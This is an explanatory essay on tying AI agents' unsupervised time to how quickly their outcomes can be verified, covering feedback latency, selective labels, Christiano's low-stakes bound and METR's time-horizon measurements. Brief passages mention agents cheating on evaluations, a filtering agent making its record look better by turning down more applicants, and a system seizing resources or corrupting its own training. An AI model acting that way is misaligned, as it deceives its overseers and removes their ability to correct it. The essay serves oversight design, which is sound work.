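# Limiting AI agents' autonomy by how quickly their outcomes can be verified

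## What does it mean to verify what an agent has done?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Given a goal, it picks an action, such as a search, a database query or a file edit, reads the result, and picks the next action, until it finishes or something stops it. A person can notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may already have moved money or overwritten a customer record by the time anyone reads the log. Companies that deploy agents therefore have to decide how long to let them act without supervision. One proposal is to let an agent act alone for longer when people can find out sooner whether its work was good.

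Whether the proposal makes sense depends on what counts as verifying an outcome. Passing a test, leaving a database in the right state and helping a customer are different outcomes, and they can be checked at different times.

### From request to result

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, describes agents as models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. At each step, the agent should get what Anthropic calls "ground truth", such as the result of a tool call or the output of code it has run. The agent can pause for human input at checkpoints or when it meets an obstacle, and developers commonly add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of steps.

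When a customer asks an online shop for a refund, an agent might look up the refund policy, verify the customer's identity, issue the payment, send a confirmation and close the ticket. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's 2026 guide to testing, uses four graders for a task like this. The first inspects the records to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund has gone through. The second looks for the required tool calls, including the identity check and a refund within a limit of 100. The third allows at most ten turns of conversation. The fourth is an AI judge, a model that grades another model's work, and it assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. Each grader is a check, which here means any test, review or measurement that can reject an agent's work. Anthropic presents them as development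 tests, but a shop could run some of them live, verifying the customer's identity before the payment and inspecting the records after it.

More can go wrong than these graders cover. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, sets out a chain of conditions for safe delegation. The agent must interpret the request correctly, and the requester must have the authority to make it. Each action must be permissible under current conditions, and the environment must carry it out as assumed. Someone must then observe the final state and the important side effects, and a failure must trigger containment or recovery. Checking one of these conditions gives little information about the others. In the refund case, the agent might mistake a complaint about late delivery for a request for money, or the payment provider might drop the transaction after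 reporting success.

People can check an agent's work at several points, by approving the plan, confirming a payment, watching the run, or inspecting the finished work. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later tool call, while an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They add that if the agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

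The central quantity here is the unsupervised interval, the time an agent acts between two points at which someone or something outside it can both check the work and stop it. A log that a manager reads the next morning does not shorten the interval overnight. An automatic rule that blocks refunds above 100 does shorten it, but only for errors of that type. An agent rereading its own work does not count as a check, because nothing outside the agent has intervened.

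### Four durations

People discussing long-running agents tend to mix up four lengths of time: how long the agent runs, how long the same task would take a person, how long a check takes, and how long the real result takes to appear.

An agent can do far more than a few minutes of human work in a few minutes of running time. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and the interviewed teams reported that agents working on this scale still outperformed human baselines tenfold. Most of the agents (68%) took at most ten steps before a person intervened, though newer models have probably made that figure out of date. Researchers often rate agents by their time horizon, which is the length of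 task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a time horizon of eight hours as permission to leave an agent alone for eight hours, because human completion time is a stand-in for a task's complexity and doesn't directly measure how long an agent can safely go unattended.

Checks themselves take time. Automated software tests may finish in seconds, but an A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results, takes days or weeks, according to Anthropic. Checking a long piece of work can also take a long time. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for verifying reports, workbooks and software patches, a model investigates ten attempts at the same task and judges their claims one by one against evidence, which delays the answer.

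Feedback latency is the time from an action until anyone can know its real result. It often differs from the time the check itself takes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats feedback latency and the limits of human cognition as constraints on how far the cost of verification can fall.

When an agent writes code that does not compile, the compiler rejects it within seconds, and there is no later result to wait for. A machine-checked proof might take an agent days and a mathematician years to find, but once it is written in a formal language, a program can usually check each step in a small fraction of that time. Verifying the proof does not require waiting for real-world results either, provided that the formal statement expresses the theorem people had in mind.

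A marketing change can be quick to make but slow to verify. An agent can rewrite a headline in seconds, and a person could do it in an hour, but enough customers must see both versions before the sales figures show which one works better. An agent can also screen a pile of job applications in minutes, and a reviewer can reread its reasoning the same afternoon, but the new employee's performance won't show for months whether the choice was sound. With a drug candidate, a laboratory can test fairly soon whether a molecule binds to its target, but finding out whether it helps patients requires clinical trials, which can take years. The binding test is a proxy signal, something measured early in place of the real outcome, and many molecules that bind well never become useful medicines.

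Because these durations vary independently, a limit in hours can miss its purpose. A two-hour cap would interrupt the proof search, whose result is easy to check, but let the hiring agent finish its whole pile. The safety concern is exposure, the harm that can build up before anyone finds and corrects an error. Exposure depends partly on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an agent makes a serious error if it has not already made one, and partly on how long the error goes unnoticed. Suppose an agent screens 200 applications a day using a faulty criterion, and nobody notices the fault for 100 working days. The fault will have affected 20,000 applications, even if no run lasted longer than ten minutes.

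### Results that nobody sees

Waiting longer does not always help. Observability is whether, and how completely, anyone can see a result or an action, however long they wait. The drug trial's result arrives late but is fairly clear if the trial is well designed. The marketing result is noisy because sales also change with the season and competitors' prices, so a single week's figures may be weak evidence of the new headline's effect. Some results never appear because the decision itself prevents them.

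Lending is the standard example. A bank that approves a loan eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but if it refuses, nobody finds out whether the refusal was a mistake. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, gave this difficulty its name, "labels" being the machine-learning term for recorded outcomes. Its example was bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that researchers observe crimes only by defendants whom a judge released, which makes it hard to say how an algorithm that would have released different people would have performed. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, adds hiring, where an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired.

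D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to compare an algorithm with its human loan officers. The company could make the comparison only where the algorithm was stricter than the officers, because the officers had made those loans and the records showed whether the borrowers defaulted. It had no repayment records for loans that the algorithm would have approved but the officers had refused.

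D'Amour also uses a statistical method by Ben-Michael and colleagues to show how much uncertainty this leaves. Suppose the officers refused ten of every 100 applicants whom the algorithm would have approved. If all ten would have defaulted, the algorithm makes ten more errors than the officers on this group. If all ten would have repaid, it makes ten fewer. If both kinds of error count equally, the true difference could lie anywhere in a range 20 errors wide, and more data from the same officers making the same decisions would not narrow it. Leaving out the refused applicants does not solve the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants alone systematically misstated a lending algorithm's accuracy for applicants as a whole.

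Some of the missing information can be recovered. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which means that lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. A lender can go further and deliberately approve some doubtful applicants, at the risk that they won't repay. Wei studies this choice in a simplified model where all applicants look alike. A lender that stops approving applicants gets no new evidence, so its beliefs stop changing. If future gains count for less than present ones, the best policy starts lenient, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and may end in permanent refusal. If only the long-run average counts, the best policy always keeps some chance of approval.

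The same problem can arise for any agent that filters, such as one that turns down applicants or discards drug candidates, because its wrongful rejections don't appear in the results. The agent can even make its record look better by becoming stricter, since fewer approvals mean fewer visible failures. A long history without recorded errors is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a filtering agent than for one that fixes software.

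### Outcome, final state and conduct

Even when everything an agent did is visible, people may check different things. An agent that books flights may end its run by reporting that it has booked the flight. Anthropic distinguishes this report from the outcome, which it defines as whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. "Final state" is a better name for the database entry, because the traveller's outcome comes later, when they get to the right city on the right day at an acceptable price. Checking the final state catches an agent that reports a booking it never made, but it catches a booking for the wrong day only if someone has told the checker which day the traveller meant.

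Conduct is how the agent reached the final state. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, includes a checker that can distinguish an agent that adds a calendar event with the wrong location and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. Both calendars end up identical, but in a real office the first agent might already have sent everyone an invitation to the wrong building.

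Developers and researchers disagree somewhat about how closely to check the steps an agent takes. Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced more than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. In one flight-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the written rules because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) put more weight on the process in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They accept that tracking an agent's intermediate steps takes more resources than inspecting its result, but consider it essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the product.

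Examining an agent's conduct matters more when outcomes are slow. An employer cannot wait months for performance reviews before deciding whether to let a screening agent handle tomorrow's applications, so it must check the shortlist itself and how the agent produced it. Both checks leave a blind share, the fraction of errors that a check misses and only the real outcome reveals. For example, a shortlist can meet every written criterion and still be poor if the criteria predict job performance badly.

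### Properties of the task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including its complexity, expected duration and cost, and the tools, data access and human skills it requires. The list also includes uncertainty, which covers ambiguity in the inputs and environment as well as doubt about success. Criticality is how severe the consequences would be if the task went wrong, and constraints are the operational, ethical and legal limits on how to do it. Contextuality is how much background information the agent needs and how sensitive that information is. Subjectivity is how much success depends on taste, as with a request for a compelling logo.

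The remaining two, verifiability and reversibility, matter most for how long an agent can work unsupervised. Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to validate the outcome. It is high for mathematical proofs and formally verified code, where automated checking can replace trust in the agent, and low for open-ended research, which requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it to an outside party, executing a financial trade, or deleting a database is not.

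The framework also uses verifiability to decide how to divide up work, an approach called "contract-first decomposition". The delegator hands over a task only if its result can be verified precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. This works well for much of software, but less well when the difficulty lies in the task as a whole. Zhu and Cai note that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to an impermissible result. Splitting up a drug programme also doesn't make patients respond to a treatment any sooner.

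Feedback latency is not one of the eleven characteristics. "Duration" refers to the time the agent needs to carry out the task, and a delay in seeing the result counts, if at all, as part of the effort of validation. Yet extra reviewers can help when a task takes a lot of work to check today, and they do little when nobody can check it until next year, so the two cases call for different arrangements. The table below therefore treats latency separately. Its entries are rough, and several could change with the details of a deployment.

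| Task | Feedback latency | Observability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a compiler error | Seconds | Complete for whether the code compiles, partial for whether it does its job | High; a developer can restore the old version |
| Producing a machine-checked proof | Short, once the formal proof exists | Complete, if the formal statement matches the intended theorem | High |
| Changing a marketing headline | Days or weeks | Noisy; needs many customers and a comparison group | High for the text, lower for the impression it made |
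| Choosing whom to hire | Months | Partial; nobody sees how rejected candidates would have performed | Low |
| Refusing a loan | Unlimited; the result never appears | None for repayment | Partial; the lender can reconsider, but the applicant may have lost the purchase |
| Advancing a drug candidate to trials | Years | Good for the drug under trial, none for the candidates set aside | High on paper, low once patients have taken it |

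## Why might slow verification justify a limit on autonomy?

Employers had to decide how long to leave people unsupervised well before AI agents existed. Two strands of research on human work come close to the idea that slow feedback should limit autonomy.

### Evidence from human work

In the 1950s Elliott Jaques, a consultant to the British firm Glacier Metals, wanted a fairer way to settle pay disputes. He proposed measuring a job's responsibility by its "time-span of discretion". He defined discretion as the part of a job that a manager cannot specify in advance and has to leave to the worker's judgement. Nobody can measure the amount of judgement directly, so he measured how long it goes unchecked. Laner, Crossman and Baker explain in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1969) that this period originally ended at the "review point", when enough slightly substandard decisions had accumulated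 for the manager to notice. Checks partway through a task did not count, because managers could judge a worker's discretion only from the finished result.

A manager who assigns a series of tasks and reviews them only occasionally may discover poor judgement when the worker has finished three and is halfway through a fourth. The manager must then either let the worker carry on until the next review or return to assigning one task at a time. Laner and colleagues add that slightly poor work usually comes to light later than slightly slow work, sometimes much later. The same is probably true of agents. For example, a dashboard can immediately show how many applications an agent has screened, but not how well it chose among them.

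Jaques later simplified the measure to the longest target completion time of any task in the job. Gould (1985) used this version in *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries* to study 37 positions in four libraries, and found time-spans between two weeks and eighteen months. In Jaques's scheme, a managing director's time-span is five to ten years. Organisations therefore give their longest unchecked periods to their most senior people, whose work often cannot show results sooner. This suggests that slow feedback is a reason to choose carefully who does the work, which is different from requiring the work to come in short pieces. However, Laner and colleagues report that equally competent analysts using the measure got different readings for the same wage-earning jobs, and Glacier's workers refused to let it replace collective bargaining.

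*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting professionals' intuitions. Klein had spent his career admiring experts and Kahneman had documented their mistakes, but they agreed that the environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and that the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". For example, experienced nurses in a neonatal unit could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. A trader's feeling about a stock deserves less trust, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

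Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups, since people without skill can feel just as sure. Misleading feedback can also do more harm than no feedback. One early twentieth-century physician accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients. An agent that predicts which customers will cancel, and then pesters them with offers, could similarly cause the cancellations it predicted.

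These conditions apply only partly to AI. A manager may see the results of ten hires in a decade, but developers can train a model on thousands of old cases whose outcomes are already known. Kahneman and Klein favour algorithms over loan officers because algorithms apply weak cues consistently. In a review of 136 studies that they cite, mechanical predictions beat clinicians' judgements in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in eight. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to doubt the human supervisor's judgement as well as the agent's. Someone who reviews an agent's shortlist of job candidates may have had no better opportunity than the agent to learn who will do well.

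### The exposure argument

A more direct argument for a limit is that an agent can do damage before anyone corrects it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, formalized this idea mathematically by defining a "low-stakes" setting, where any small number of decisions matters little. People in this setting care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

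The definition uses two quantities. The first, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the most that one decision can cost, compared with the best alternative and assuming good decisions afterwards. The second, k, is the delay before the system is retrained on that decision, counted in decisions: the model making decision number t + k has learned from everything up to decision t. Over T decisions, the goal is for the system to lose no more than

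O(ρk√T)

compared with an aligned system, meaning one that pursues what its operators want. The O means "at most proportional to" once T is large. If the number of decisions quadruples, the permitted total loss only doubles, so the average loss per decision keeps falling. The system may do badly at first, or after circumstances change, as long as it goes on learning. Christiano adds that the bound means something only if ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

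Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each wrong decision costs at most $20. If verifying an outcome takes one day, the agent could lose up to 1,000 × $20, or $20,000, before anyone can detect the first error. If it takes ninety days, the agent could lose up to 90,000 × $20, or $1.8 million. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, but its errors can accumulate for ninety times as long in the second.

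The full bound deteriorates even faster. A system that never learned anything could lose at most ρT, so the bound adds information only when k√T is smaller than T, or when T exceeds k² (setting the hidden constant to one). With a day's delay, that takes a million decisions, or a little under three years at this pace. With ninety days' delay, it takes 8.1 billion decisions, or about 22,000 years. Actual losses could be far lower than the bound, but with a long delay the bound is too high to reassure anyone within a useful period.

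The argument rests on demanding assumptions, including that developers can score every decision correctly. Christiano reasons that continual retraining could then meet the goal. The mathematics supports this for a simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. A system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training would not be in a low-stakes setting, because ρ would be enormous. Shortening k would do little good in that case, since one decision could cause a catastrophe.

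Strictly speaking, k is a retraining delay, which can be much shorter than the delay before an outcome is known. A company might retrain its hiring agent every night on reviewers' scores but not learn how well the new employees perform for a year. Applying the bound to outcome delay therefore extends it, which is reasonable to the extent that nobody can train on a result that doesn't exist yet. Christiano notes that feedback on some decisions takes years, and responds by lowering the target so that the system only has to do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what was known at the time. Developers could then score a hire on whether it was sensible given the application, without waiting for a performance review. This removes much of the delay but makes the evaluation depend on the scorer's judgement.

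Christiano also warns that keeping decisions small isn't enough to make them safe. Even if safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, things can still deteriorate if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing. Checking every step might not prevent this, because each step could pass without looking alarming.

Even if the exposure argument is sound, it supports a limit on the number or value of an agent's decisions more directly than a limit on how long the agent runs. When verification takes ninety days, splitting the same 1,000 daily decisions into shorter runs leaves exposure at $1.8 million. To get back to $20,000, the company would have to cut the agent to about 11 decisions a day or cap the cost of any decision at about 22 cents.

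### The cost argument

Catalini and colleagues arrive at a similar worry through labour economics. In their model, an agent's output is productive only if a person can afford to verify it, and the cost of doing so is

cost to verify = wage × feedback latency ÷ expertise

If a reviewer earns $100 an hour and has an expertise score of one, verifying a compiler error that shows up in a second costs about three cents. Verifying the quality of a new employee, which becomes clear after six months, or about 1,000 working hours, costs $100,000. A reviewer with five times the expertise and three times the wage would lower that cost to $60,000. But if wages rise faster than expertise, hiring better reviewers makes verification more expensive, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call "verification cost disease".

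The model sorts tasks into four zones, based on whether automation is worthwhile and whether verification is affordable. Automating a task is worthwhile when it costs less than paying a person to do it. Verifying the result is affordable when the cost stays within a budget, defined as the most anyone would pay to be sure of the result. The names in the table come from the model, but the examples are only illustrations.

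| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone, such as fixing a compiler error | Runaway Risk Zone, such as screening job applicants |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone, such as repairing an old staircase | Pure Tacit Zone, such as raising a child well |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Nothing comparable moves them from right to left, because human time remains scarce and real outcomes still take time to appear, so the Runaway Risk Zone grows. Companies still have a reason to deploy agents there, because they keep the gains while other people bear some of the harm. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an article for MIT's business school, Catalini compares the result to technical debt, which builds up unnoticed and eventually has to be dealt with.

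The weak point is the assumption that an hour of waiting counts the same as an hour of work. A manager waiting to see how a new employee turns out can do other things, and can wait for two hundred employees at once. Catalini and colleagues defend the assumption by treating the wait as a "duration of liability". A venture capitalist, for example, remains answerable for an investment for years, even if assessing it took only a few afternoons.

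Liability is a real cost, but the investor's hourly pay is a poor measure of it, because liability depends on how much money is at risk and how likely the investment is to fail. Doubling the investor's salary would change neither. Waiting two weeks for the results of a headline test creates almost no liability if the headline can do little harm. The formula also has no separate term for the work of checking. A reviewer might need three days to go through a long contract even if no later event will reveal more about its quality.

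A more plausible calculation would add the wages for the hours spent checking to the losses likely to build up before the result is known. Many slow, low-stakes tasks would then move out of the Runaway Risk Zone, while a few quick ones, such as a large irreversible payment, would move into it.

Dividing by expertise raises another difficulty. Catalini and colleagues suppose that an experienced person can sense how a slow task will turn out, which shortens the effective wait. But Kahneman and Klein's findings suggest that this skill develops mainly where feedback is fast, and personnel selectors, who wait months for results, are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. If the skill does depend on fast feedback, people are least likely to have it in slow domains, where the formula relies on it most, and the problem there is worse than the model implies.

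Catalini and colleagues derive a limit on the scale of deployment. They multiply the amount of agent labour by the share that people cannot verify and by the agents' degree of misalignment, and require the product to stay within a fixed risk budget. Suppose misalignment is 0.1 on a scale from zero to one, and people can verify 80% of the work. The risky part is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2% of the total, and a budget of 100 units allows 5,000 units of agent labour. If people can verify only half the work, the risky part rises to 5% and the ceiling falls to 2,000 units. As in the exposure argument, slow verification limits how much work agents do, but gives little guidance on how long any one agent should run.

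### When a time limit changes nothing

Stopping an agent more often reduces harm only if someone learns something when it stops. Suppose an agent screening job applications wrongly rejects five an hour because of a faulty criterion. After eight hours, it has made 40 mistakes. The company then shortens the agent's runs to one hour, and a reviewer checks after each run that the shortlist meets the written criteria. If the faulty criterion is one of the written ones, every shortlist passes and the agent still makes 40 mistakes in eight hours.

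A reviewer who was certain to recognise the fault would stop the agent after the first hour, with five mistakes. If each review had an independent 50% chance of catching the fault, the expected number of mistakes would be about ten. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a reviewer who misses a fault in one review will often miss it in the next for the same reason. When a check is informative, how often to run it depends partly on the resources it requires.

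Having a person at the end of a run doesn't guarantee a useful check either. *Soei* (2026), a study of AI agents in software engineering, examined work episodes that all had a human at the end. About one in four of the episodes that changed code still finished unverified. The study proposes asking what independent evidence shows that a change works, and whether that evidence is newer than the change. A test result from before the agent's last edit can't show that the edit works, even if someone looked at the result afterwards.

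People may also pay less attention as checks multiply. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. A company that replaces one careful review with eight hurried ones could catch fewer errors.

The strength of a check seems to matter more than its speed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, argues that a discovery is trustworthy exactly when "a verifier, not the model's own judgment, decides what counts". It ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest verification signals, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. Human judgement, weak signals and a model's own opinion are near the bottom. A model can give its opinion in seconds, while a laboratory measurement may take days, but the measurement gives an agent's supervisors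 better grounds for letting it continue.

The timing of the signal also matters. Ding and colleagues describe CAMEO, a materials-science system older than today's language-model agents, in which a physical measurement determines each new experiment. In ChatBattery, a more recent system, laboratory synthesis confirms a candidate only after the search has finished. Laboratory results can reveal a bad candidate in both systems, but they can redirect the search only in CAMEO. Of the nine systems in the survey that feed their results back into their next step, CAMEO is the only one with this kind of outside validation. Seven others rely on internal scores or similar metrics, and the developers of the ninth claim a feedback loop without showing how it works.

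This is evidence about how developers build research agents, and it doesn't show that weak signals caused harm. A rule that tied an agent's autonomy to the strength of the signal would also be hard to write, because it would need much clearer levels of autonomy. When a second coder independently labelled ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two coders agreed on the level only half the time.

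Outside research, strong checks are easiest to find in software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes tests, code-checking tools and assertions as relatively strong signals for coding agents. It also describes a trade-off in which loose constraints let an agent explore more but raise the risk of harmful actions, while tight ones can block useful work. A time limit tightens the constraint on every action equally, including those a test would have caught.

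Fast feedback doesn't guarantee safety. In Murray's article, Catalini's example of hidden risk is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. Traders could watch prices fall in real time, but the crash unfolded within minutes, faster than people could understand what the systems were doing. Fast feedback is useful only if someone can interpret the result and intervene before the next harmful action.

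Short runs can still help when outcomes are slow to verify. A reviewer who cannot yet judge the result may notice that the agent has strayed from its instructions or started using an unfamiliar tool. Stopping also lets the company act on new information, such as a fault that another customer has found in the same model, and reconsider whether to continue. These benefits come from checking the agent's conduct or receiving new information, so a company that wants them should design its stops around one or the other.

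### Should stakes, reversibility or reliability set the limit?

Delay is one of several factors that determine how much harm an agent does before anyone corrects it. A simple estimate is

expected harm = decisions per day × chance of error × cost per error × days until discovery

In the earlier example, an agent that errs 1% of the time and whose mistakes take ninety days to discover would be expected to do 1,000 × 0.01 × $20 × 90 = $18,000 of harm. An agent that errs half the time but whose mistakes are discovered within a day would be expected to do $10,000. Some people would therefore limit a different factor.

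One alternative is to limit the stakes. Laner and colleagues describe a proposal by their co-author Crossman to replace Jaques's time-span with a "span of resource deployment". This is the total amount of resources, including staff time, equipment and supplies, that a manager lets a subordinate commit before checking how well they are being used. The measure is attractive for AI agents because they can commit resources at very different rates. An agent that spends ten dollars a day on advertising could go unchecked for a month, but one that moves a million dollars a minute would need a check within the hour. Crossman's measure still requires a review interval, however, because the amount an agent commits before a check depends on how long it waits for one. Stakes and delay therefore have to be considered together, and a cap on each transaction will miss the harm from thousands of small ones.

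Others would let an agent run for a long time as long as it does nothing irreversible. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that started working on its own after its user had been away for more than thirty minutes, and continued overnight. It was allowed to inspect the system, write reports, create tools and carry out reversible maintenance on the local machine, but not to make payments, publish anything externally or make destructive changes to the system. The user didn't have to verify each result quickly, because they could undo the work in the morning.

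This arrangement works well for a personal computer, but less well when nobody realises that anything needs undoing. If a company keeps backups for thirty days, it can recover a wrongly altered record on day 29 but perhaps not on day 31. Other people may also have acted on the record in the meantime. An action is reversible in practice only if someone discovers the error while it can still be undone, so feedback latency still matters, but it should be compared with how long reversal remains possible.

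The remaining alternative is to give agents more freedom once they have proved reliable. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, follows the principle that "autonomy must follow evidence". Its agents can read files and edit the user's own workflow and data directories without approval, but they need a person's consent to write elsewhere or submit any workflow to run. Before relaxing that rule for a type of action, such as resubmitting a repaired workflow, the developers want evidence that agents can do it reliably without human correction. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing, requiring more scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy. It presents this as a design requirement and does not claim to have proved that the extra testing makes agents safe enough.

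Reliability should count for a lot, since an agent that almost never errs does little harm even when feedback is slow. Considering reliability also avoids restricting a good agent just because it works in a field where results take a long time to verify. But a capable agent need not automatically get more freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and defines its levels by the user's role, from operating the agent directly to merely observing it. A company could keep a very reliable agent under an approver's control because even a rare mistake would be intolerable.

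An agent's reliability is harder to establish when results arrive late. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 independent results in a row without an error. An agent that makes ten decisions a day makes 300 in a month, but if each result takes ninety days, the last one arrives on day 120. If each takes two years, the company may well have replaced the model before the record is complete, so the evidence would be about an agent it no longer uses. Tests on old cases with known results can shorten the wait if the new cases resemble the old ones.

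## How do agents perform on long tasks with and without quick feedback?

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They show agents completing longer and longer tasks, but they use tasks that a program can score as soon as the agent finishes. There is less evidence about work that can't be scored quickly, and much of it comes from single runs.

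### How METR measures a time horizon

To find an agent's time horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

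The agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff review suspicious runs, because agents sometimes cheat. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

α is the agent's ability, and β sets how fast its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When that chance is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = α ÷ β.

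The 50% figure can make an agent look more dependable than it is. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the curve's slope, β, is 0.7, its 80% horizon is about four hours and its 99% horizon is about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon partly depends on the 50% one. METR (2026) explained in a January note that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The measurements are therefore weakest at success rates well above 50%, which a company usually needs before it can leave an agent alone.

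An agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If supervisors could tell in advance which tasks an agent always fails, they could withhold those and let it work unsupervised on the others.

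METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. By this definition, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Likewise, an agent that screens 200 job applications a day is doing a short task 200 times. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, is a typical long task.

### The November 2026 update

When METR introduced the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) estimated the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR (2026) released an enlarged set of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer, so the results depended increasingly on how METR analysed the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake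 had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, while the estimates for older models changed less. By May, METR was warning that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November 20 update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year,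 compared with a little over threefold at the original pace.

METR also included tasks that call for judgement and relate to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored, and in another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article and reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

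Designing a test is a good example of work without clear, fast feedback. An agent can write the instructions and the scoring program and run both without errors, yet the test may measure nothing of interest. Only an experienced researcher, or months of using the test on real models, could reveal the flaw. However, a count of useful designs shows little about how close the best of them came, and a later model could improve a great deal and still produce no useful designs. Scoring philosophical arguments provides different evidence because a person can do it in one sitting. A model that does it badly has a problem with judgement that would exist even if it only worked alone for short periods.

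### How far can the measurements be trusted?

Critics have mostly accepted that horizons are growing exponentially but have questioned the individual numbers. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the older set of 228 tasks with results from 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data, they found that difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than METR's. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they recommend rechecking the relationship between time and difficulty whenever someone adds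 longer tasks.

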